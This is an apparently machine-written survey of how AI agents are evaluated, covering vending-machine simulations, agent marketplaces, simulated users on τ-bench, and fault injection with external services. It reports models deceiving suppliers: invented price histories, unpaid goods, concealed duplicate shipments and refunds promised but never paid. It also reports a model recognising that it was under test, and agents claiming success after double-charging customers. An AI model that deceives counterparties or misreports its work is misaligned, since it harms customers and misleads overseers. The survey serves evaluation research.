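The 14.3% average has no baseline, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. It falls to 9.2% without Claude Haiku 4.5, which committed misconduct in half of its runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model judge identified the misconduct, so some cases may be mistaken. Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so a test that recorded only payouts would have missed it.

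### Scoring a business by its bank balance

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and deals with customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

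Customers also lose money when an agent promises a refund and never pays it, and the unpaid refund stays in the agent's balance as profit. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, never paid it, and finished with $8,017, the highest balance of the three models compared. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a competitive version of the test, and invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers.

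The evidence is too weak to conclude that deception earns an agent more money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reports no deception by that model and a much lower balance than its predecessor's. But the post also describes ordinary mistakes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. A high or low balance therefore doesn't show whether an agent was honest, so a tester has to read its emails.

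The emails may not show how an agent would treat a real supplier, either. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model also suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

### Agents trading for real people

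In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees for one week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and consulted no one once trading had begun. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

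On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the owner and $65 when Opus did.

The participants did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Asking users about their satisfaction would therefore not have revealed a real loss of money.

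Money isn't a complete measure either. One participant asked his agent not to haggle, because the other traders were his colleagues and he wanted them to think he was nice. Gaining a few dollars by bargaining hard would have been a bad result for him. Another participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which would have been a bad purchase even at a low price.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees traded books, measured how well agents captured their users' preferences. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and less because of how they traded. TERMS-Bench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench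 both give the agent an exact reservation value at the start, so neither would detect a failure caused by missing information about the user.

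## Simulated users as substitutes for people

When a test tells an agent exactly what the user wants, the agent doesn't have to ask. Most tests that do make it ask, including τ-bench and SWE-INTERACT, use a language model to play the user, because recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive. The score measures how the agent performs with that model. Using it to predict how the agent will perform with real customers assumes that the model is a good enough substitute for them.

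There are three standards for judging a substitute:

- *Individual fidelity*: the simulated user pursues the same goal, keeps the same requirements and writes in the same manner as the particular person it represents.
- *Population fidelity*: simulated users as a group behave like real users as a group. If 15% of customers' messages contain a polite phrase, about 15% of the simulated messages do too.
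- *Ranking agreement*: agents finish in the same order with simulated users as with people.

A simulator can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose half of a shop's customers write a few words at a time and half write long paragraphs. A simulator that gives every customer the opposite style matches none of them individually, but it still reproduces the overall mix of styles. A simulator that overstates every agent's success rate by ten points still ranks the agents correctly. One that sounds lifelike but overlooks one agent's mistakes will rank that agent too high.

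Someone choosing between two agents only needs tests with simulated users to rank them the same way as tests with people. A company that wants to know how many customers its agent will help needs the success rates in the two kinds of test to match, a property called *calibration*. A developer looking for weaknesses needs simulated users who run into the same problems as people.

### 451 people on τ-bench

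Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. Each person read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat with the agent, and filled in a survey. Three groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, for 495 conversations in total. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

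The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance cannot explain the 14-point gap. The agent did worse than with people when the customer was one of four models fine-tuned to imitate users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following a complex role. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

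In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode. The agent couldn't find the account, so the person had to try again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

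To measure such differences, the researchers counted features of users' messages in four areas:

| Area | What they counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, very short messages | Messages of three words or fewer: GPT-4o 1.0%, people 29.0% |
| Information pattern | How much the user says early on, and how many IDs, emails and long numbers each message contains | Such identifiers per message: UserLM-8B 4.8, people 2.6 |
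| Clarification | Uncertainty, certainty, questions, challenges | Messages expressing uncertainty: GPT-4o 14.6%, people 7.3% |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | Messages changing approach: GPT-4o 19.1%, people 8.4% |

If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a politeness score of 48. The score for very short messages is only 7. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator would score 100 for politeness if every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, even though real customers vary. The score therefore measures only part of population fidelity. The error-reaction scores need particular care because the program counts angry words and changes of approach whether or not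 the agent has just made a mistake.

The researchers also calculated a calibration error. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated users and with people at each level:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the success rates with simulated users and with people. An error of 0.1 means the two rates differ by 10 percentage points on average.

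The User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100: the four behavioural areas, calibration (100 × (1 − error)), and how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three human groups with one another.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, though these results give no reason to assume so.

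The index can also hide how well a simulator does on the quality a tester cares about. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 for error reaction but only 45 for communication style. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low index of 61.9, but its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people and lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.119. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have been the better choice for forecasting a success rate, even though it sounded less like a customer.

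Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. As intended, its share of polite messages fell, from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

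The people in the study were also playing customers, following written instructions. GPT-5 screened their conversations and removed those in which someone had played the part badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check, it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had labeled acceptable. If the screening removed confused or impatient people, the agent's success rate with ordinary customers may be lower than 63.6%. The rate could also be higher, because people following written instructions can misread them and ask for the wrong thing, which is less likely when the need is their own.

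### When the customer and the program disagree

The survey asked people whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had scored 0 to be successful. Of the conversations it had scored 1, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, leaving 67% successful. People were therefore about as likely to report success when the program's score was 0 as when it was 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same in both groups.

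Neither verdict can be taken as the truth. A customer cannot see the shop's database, so if the agent promises a refund to a gift card but sends it to PayPal, the customer leaves satisfied even though the records are wrong. A customer may also be pleased because the agent granted something the policy forbids. Participants in this study saw some traces of the agent's tool calls, but the panel beside the chat contained only their instructions and the rules for playing the role, so they had little to check those traces against.

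The program does not measure the quality of service. An agent that asks for the same order number four times can still get full marks, while one that finds a second acceptable solution gets zero. Some of the zeros are scoring errors caused by known faults in the airline tasks.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the survey's answer options. One option was that the task had failed because of a policy, which the agent clearly explained. The program gave full marks to 81% of the conversations with this answer. Both judgments can be correct in these cases, because the customer did not get what they wanted and the agent was right to refuse. If the 33% includes such refusals, the real disagreement is smaller than that figure suggests.

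To settle the other cases, a reviewer would need to know the policy and see both the conversation and the final records. The study includes no such review, so it is unclear how much of the 70.6% comes from the program's errors and how much from customers who wrongly believed that all was well. The difference matters to developers, who would fix the test if the program was wrong but fix the agent if the customers were mistaken.

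A simulated user cannot easily supply the missing opinion either. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a scale with a 2-point range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again and slightly lower ratings for task success.

### Which people the simulator resembles

A single simulated customer stands in for people who write very differently. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this substitution on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted 4 of 18 selected tasks. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so participants would write as they normally do.

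Before involving people, they changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by a few points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is as large as many differences between competing agents. (Changing the simulated developer in SWE-INTERACT moved the average by only about 2 points.)

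The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with the African American Vernacular English speakers. The difference remained clear in a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

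With African American Vernacular English speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% with the other group). This might mean that it misunderstood them more often, but race and dialect coincide in this sample, and participants may also have differed in how they followed the instructions. A test with one simulated customer would not have found the gap between the groups. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0%, which happens to match one group's rate but is more than 10 points higher than the other's.

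Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. Some of the human mistakes may come from role-playing, but real customers also leave out details and misunderstand questions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's errors and might never teach the agent to catch customers' mistakes.

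### Sorting tasks by noisy runs

Seshadri and colleagues also found that tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. On three of the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On three moderately difficult tasks, its success rate was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

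Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each retail task five times with a simulated user, grouped the tasks by number of successes, and took three tasks from each group. They also used those five runs to calculate the simulated success rate. But an agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. Repeating the runs would usually produce a higher rate for that group, whether with people or the same simulator.

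We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the tasks' true success rates with a simulated user are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A task with c successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (c + 1) / 7.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated rate used in the study | Rate expected in new simulated runs | Rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
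| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Sorting could therefore explain about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks but only about 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. Sorting also makes simulated users look too optimistic on the easiest tasks, because a task with five successes has an expected true rate of 86%. The study reports this pattern for participants outside the United States.

The same calculation gives an average gap of 8.6 points across the six groups of tasks, even for a simulator that matched people perfectly. The calibration error in the study was 15.1 points for all US participants and 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. The 8.6 figure is rough, because the true rates are unlikely to be spread exactly evenly and each group has only three tasks. But it suggests that much of the reported error would disappear if the researchers reran the simulated users on the chosen tasks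 and compared people with the new runs.

They came close to doing this when they told the simulated user to limit its polite phrases. In the new runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which they interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. However, if the true rates are evenly spread, about 11 of the 18 tasks would change groups on a rerun with the same prompt.

The dialect gap does not have this problem, because it compares two groups of people without using the simulated rates.

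### Comparing the two human studies

The two studies seem to disagree about whether simulated users make an agent look better or worse, but they differ in more than their conclusions:

| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18 retail, three from each of six difficulty groups |
| People | 451 in the US, about two thirds White | About 340 in four countries; US sample divided by dialect and age |
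| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US) |
| Success with simulated users | Higher for most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Calibration error with GPT-4o as the user | 0.096 | 0.151 (US) |

Success with people was lower in the second study partly because it used an older agent and equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Nearly half of its US participants also belonged to the group that the agent served worse. In both studies, the agent usually looked better on average with simulated users than with people. Simulated users were also too polite in both. In the second study, polite phrases appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and about half that share of people's messages.

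The remaining conflict concerns the hardest tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator would hardly affect a task's level. They also measured a baseline of 0.081 for how much groups of people differed from one another. GPT-4o's error of 0.096 is small by that standard. But calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show whether simulated users were too pessimistic on hard tasks. The evidence that many simulators are too optimistic overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too pessimistic about hard tasks.

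Neither study tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, because in each study people spoke to only one agent. A simulator that overstates success by 10 points may do so equally for every agent, or more for agents that handle incomplete information badly. To find out which, a study would need to have people use several agents.

### Planting defects in a simulator

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether several existing sets of measures for judging simulators detect problems. They started with real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things such as web apps, games and designs. A model extracted a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner from each session. A simulated user with that profile then sent the original opening message to a new agent and continued the session.

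The researchers ran each session both normally and with one of ten planted defects:

| Standard | What the defective simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Ranking agreement | Favours one agent; stays dissatisfied however well the agent works |
| Population fidelity | Approves broken work; stops early; states every requirement at the start |
| Individual fidelity | Pursues a different goal; forgets requirements; changes writing style; helps the agent to debug; changes language |

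A defect counted as detected if at least one measure in a set fell reliably. Among existing sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects, and VISTA detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, not even the simulated user switching to another language.

None of the four detected the simulated user who favoured one agent. SimulatorArena came close: it measured a small drop in ranking agreement, but the confidence interval for the drop just reached zero. This defect is serious for a leaderboard because it gives the favoured agent an advantage even though each conversation still looks reasonable. It could arise unintentionally if, for example, a model playing the user responded more favourably to the style of an agent built on the same model.

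The *VISTA* toolkit (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to check whether each message fits the simulated user's written profile, goal and knowledge. The judge does not compare the message with what a real user said, which helps to explain why plausible conversations can pass. For example, a simulated user who wants a website and praises a broken one has not contradicted the profile. In the planted-defect tests, VISTA gave higher scores to simulated users who approved broken work than to normal ones.

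Following a profile is also easier than resembling a person. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models detailed synthetic profiles and tested whether they acted in character when the task never mentioned the relevant trait. A model playing a vegan, for example, should order a dinner without animal products. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in character on 84.7% of tasks. But a profile may be wrong. In one session replayed by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the agent had suggested two speech models for a voice assistant, and the extracted profile listed them as the user's requirements. A simulated user that followed this profile perfectly would require models the person never asked for.

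Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten defects with their own set of measures. This is limited evidence, because they chose both the defects and the measures, and they counted a defect as detected if a single measure picked it up. Some of the effects were also small. When the defect was that the simulated user stopped early, their best measure for individual conversations scored the normal version higher in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their population measures improved with this defect, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and stopping early brought them closer to the human average.

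People did little better at spotting the defects. Human raters who compared a normal conversation with a defective one identified the defective one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right. A conversation that looks natural to a reader is therefore only weak evidence that the simulated user is sound.

### Ranking nine agents

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 sessions. Three of the simulators used their method with different models. To test ranking agreement, they had nine agents work with each simulator and compared how the agents ranked with a ranking based on real users' reactions. All scores are out of 100.

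| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Own method, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Own method, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three standards. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents best but came behind the Sonnet 5 simulator on both kinds of fidelity. The ranking score combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them. The researchers measured the order alone with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order as with real users minus the share in the opposite order. SimulatorArena's simulator had a τ of 0.67 and the Sonnet 5 simulator 0.44. If there were no ties, SimulatorArena's simulator matched real users on 30 of the 36 pairs that nine agents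 form, and the Sonnet 5 simulator on 26. A difference of four pairs among nine agents is too small to settle which simulator ranks agents better in general.

One pair of conversations shows how a simulated user can hide a difference between agents. A person had asked for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. In the replays, one agent delivered both image files, while the other supplied only written prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

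The simulators can also do some of the agent's work. In another session, a gamer with no coding background complained that an app was "just like not updating". The simulated version of the gamer told the agent which function call to correct. The Terra simulator included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. Such hints probably help agents that are poor at diagnosing problems more than agents that would have found the fault anyway, so they could change the agents' ranking as well as raise their scores.

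The human ranking has its own weaknesses. It is based on about 1,000 separate sessions per agent, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user's reactions. Acceptance raises an agent's score, and corrections and rejections lower it. The end of a session also raises it, even if the user gave up. Like the τ-bench participants, these users could approve work with faults they had not noticed. The same model also labelled the simulated users' reactions, so any bias it has could make the two rankings look more alike than they are. A simulator's score therefore measures how well it predicts which agents appear to satisfy users, and an agent that hides its mistakes could rank highly in both rankings.

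## External services that fail, change and act on their own

An agent that serves customers also depends on systems that other companies run. To refund an order, it may have to call a payment provider, whose system can be slow, reject the call or work differently than it did last month. A service is *external* to a test if the tester does not control its state (the records it holds), its timing (when it replies and when those records change) or its version (the interface and rules currently in use). A real shop's payment provider is external, but τ-bench's shop database is not, because the benchmark's developers wrote it and can reset it before every trial.

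### Four ways to include a service

A tester can connect the agent to the real service or replace the service in one of three ways.

| Method | What answers the agent's calls | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | The real system | Current content, real errors, real delays | Repeatability, and protection from real side effects |
| Recorded replies | Replies saved from earlier calls | Real content and formats from one moment | Any call that nobody recorded |
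| Programmed stand-in | Code with its own database | Records that change consistently when the agent acts | Any behaviour its programmers left out |
| Model imitation | A language model that has read the documentation | A plausible reply to almost any call | Any guarantee that the replies are accurate or agree with each other |

Recorded replies fail when an agent makes a call that wasn't recorded. If the recording contains a search for hotels in Lyon from 3 to 5 June, an agent that sensibly tries 3 to 6 June gets no reply. Recorded replies also don't reflect the agent's own actions, so a saved look-up may still show a booking that the agent has just cancelled. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) reports that missing replies were unavoidable even after extensive recording, because agents word the same request slightly differently. When a reply is missing, its software finds the eight most similar recorded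 calls and has a model write a reply based on them. The agent can then continue, but the hotel price it receives may be invented.

A programmed stand-in can work out a reply to a new search, but it is only as accurate as its programmers' knowledge of the service. *ClawsBench* (2026) uses stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Its developers compared the replies with ones captured from real accounts, which exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Documentation alone is a poor guide to such quirks. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replayed 50 real uses of the office application Lark on two kinds of stand-in. The one built only from documentation gave generic error messages, but an agent often needs the exact error to know what to correct. The other, whose builders had also explored how the real tools behave, came much closer to the real replies.

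### From live interfaces to stand-ins and back

ToolBench, an early large benchmark of tool use, gave agents access to 16,464 live interfaces. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested these interfaces and found that only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. It also reran four of the original methods, and all four scored lower than ToolBench had reported. The failed interfaces may not explain the whole decline, because the model ToolBench used as a judge was also unreliable. But success fell substantially when *StableToolBench* disabled some of the working tools.

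*StableToolBench* replaces direct calls to live services with a system that looks for a saved reply first, then tries the live interface, and has GPT-4 Turbo imitate the service if both fail. The system saves each new reply so that later agents get the same one. A follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 interfaces. These changes made scores comparable over time, but they also mean that an agent rarely encounters a service that is down.

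The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, made live testing easier. It lets an agent find and call tools offered by outside programs, called servers. MCP-Atlas, whose model judge proved unreliable, uses real servers. So does LiveMCPBench, which packages 70 of them, according to *MultiVerse* (2026). The correct answer on a live server can change from day to day, so *MCP-Universe* (2025) fetches the current answer when it grades, and *LiveMCP-101* (2025) runs a human-checked plan at the same time as the agent and compares the results. Both methods keep answers up to date, but two agents tested on different days still face different conditions.

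Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded calls on live servers for *DynamicMCPBench*, and 938 calls on 113 servers went through. Only 33% returned the same result. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% had clearly broken. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons; if all of those were permanent breakage, the broken share would be 26%. Servers for software developers gave identical results 90% of the time, compared with 19% for science and health servers, so a live test would be much less consistent for some tasks than for others.

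For this reason, Kamiński and colleagues score agents on recorded replies. An agent that makes a call unlike any in the recording gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the real server. Annotators reviewed 750 results from one model and agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of them. They accepted about 95% of its passes. Since the grader passed roughly half of this model's results, the annotators must have disputed nearly half of its fails. Missing recordings could explain some of these disputes, but the grader's list of acceptable tools may also be incomplete.

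### Failures that a fixed environment leaves out

Rare failures add up over a long task. If each call fails independently 2% of the time, a task with 30 calls meets at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

An agent that retries each failed call once would be stopped only about 1.2% of the time if all failures were independent. During an outage, the retry fails for the same reason as the first call, so the agent has to wait, use another service or tell the user.

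Many services also limit how often a client may call them. They usually signal this with error 429, "too many requests", but *SilentProbe* (2026) found one company's service returning error 400, which normally means a badly formed request. An agent that takes the 400 literally will rewrite a correct request when it only needs to wait. *SilentProbe* distinguished the two cases by spacing calls four seconds apart and repeating each rejected one, since a badly formed request fails every time.

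A call can also partly succeed. If an agent saves ten records and the connection drops after five, saving all ten again creates five duplicates. Other calls succeed but return old information, for example when a search index doesn't yet include an email sent a minute ago. *ChurnBench* (2026) points out that a test with a frozen set of documents cannot produce an out-of-date answer.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

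In most tests, nothing happens until the agent acts, so it can never be late. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, where messages and emails arrive on their own schedule and the clock keeps running while the model generates a response. In one task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

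Froger and colleagues measured the effect of thinking time by also running the time-sensitive tasks with the clock stopped while the model thought. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved 34.4% of the tasks with the clock stopped and none with it running, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26.7% and 8.1%. Stopping the clock therefore reversed the two models' ranking. Both models date from 2025, and thinking time may lower newer models' scores less.

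These scores also depend on how fast the provider runs the model. That is useful to a company that will use the same provider, but it makes comparisons between models less fair. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) instead advances the clock by a fixed amount for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Long reasoning still takes time, but faster hardware gives no advantage. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests whether an agent works on another task while it waits for a slow tool.

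Gaia2 also has a noisy version. The default settings are a 10% chance that a tool fails and ten random events per minute, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying software. If the 10% applies to each call, a 30-call task would have at least one failure 96% of the time. GPT-5 solved 35.4% of the noisy tasks, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five main categories. The noisy tasks come from a smaller subset, so the 13-point difference is only a rough estimate of the noise's effect.

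### A payment whose confirmation is lost

Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer $40 and the request times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be pending, or the charge may have gone through and the confirmation been lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

One remedy is a unique request key, also called an idempotency key. The agent attaches the key to its first request and every retry, and the service carries out only one request per key. The table shows how many times the customer pays.

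| What happened | Retry at once | Check for a charge, then retry if there is none | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The charge went through, but the confirmation was lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The request is delayed and goes through after the check | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a stand-in that never times out, all three agents charge the customer once and get the same score.

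In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services that fail in these ways. The instructions for each task were to perform every action exactly once, and a ledger recorded every action the services carried out. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated 0.5% of actions after a lost confirmation, but 56% when the request was delayed. When the network delivered the same request twice, they duplicated 74%, because they received no error.

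GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated no actions on faults that an immediate check could resolve, so they would have scored the same on a test with only those faults. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of actions (95% interval 13–42%) and Opus 5.5 duplicated 68% (51–82%).

Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. To guarantee that the task gets done even if the first request was lost, the agent must eventually retry. If the first request was only delayed and arrives after the retry, both will go through. In a version of the test where every service accepted keys, four models' duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Most of this risk therefore comes from the service rather than the agent. Real interfaces don't always require a key. *A Formal Analysis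 of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the checkout protocol ACP requires one in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A verifier that relied on the agent's report would miss the second charge, and so would one that compared only final balances if the agent later refunded that charge. Li's ledger counts a refunded charge as a duplicate because the customer did pay twice. *RetryBench* (2026) penalises an unjustified retry even when it causes no duplicate.

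### How much injected faults lower success

Li's method is a form of *fault injection*, the practice of causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes. Netflix engineers made it well known by disabling parts of their own live service, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to agents. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure the loss directly, running 400 tasks with simulated tools, once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an error message or a wrong value in the correct format, such as a negative stock count, and the fault either disappeared on a retry or was permanent. When a fault was permanent, the agent had to find another tool or, if there was none, stop properly.

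| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 71.3% | 76.3% | 68.8% |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 30.0% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong value, temporary | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong value, permanent | 6.0% | 9.0% | 25.3% | 34.0% |

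Claude Sonnet 4.6 led when nothing went wrong but fell behind under every kind of fault, though the gap was large only for temporary errors. Wrong values hurt results far more than error messages did. The last two columns show results when the prompt warned the agent about tool failures. The warning almost eliminated Sonnet's loss from temporary errors, so the model could retry but often didn't without the warning.

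In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found large losses. The faults they tested include renamed fields, timeouts and contradictory sources, but every task can still be solved. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored about 35 to 50 points lower with faults than without. When an agent failed, they told it what was wrong with the tools and let it continue, which recovered 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without an explanation recovered only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The agents could usually fix a problem once they knew what it was, but an agent that gets a wrong value from a real service isn't told what went wrong.

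A third experiment found much smaller effects. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected a single fault into each of 24 multi-step tasks and checked whether the agent left the same final state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. When a tool disappeared, the share fell to 39.9%. Timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values made no clear difference. Each fault occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so recovery was easier than in the permanent cases above. The low baseline also makes small losses hard to detect. Without the fault-free comparison, a tester might have blamed the faults for mismatches that occur anyway.

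Kraishan's results on noticing faults agree with the others. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the wrong value. A prompt telling agents to check each result did not help, unlike the warning in Zhu and colleagues' study, but Kraishan tested it on only two versions of one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

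These losses don't predict the loss in actual use, because the researchers chose how often faults occurred. If a share f of tasks meets a fault and each fault lowers the chance of success by d points, the overall loss is f × d. For example, if d is 40 and each task makes 30 calls, a 2% failure rate per call makes f 45% and the loss 18 points. A 0.1% failure rate makes f about 3% and the loss 1.2 points. Fault injection measures d, but f has to come from records of the live service.

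### Actions that cannot be undone

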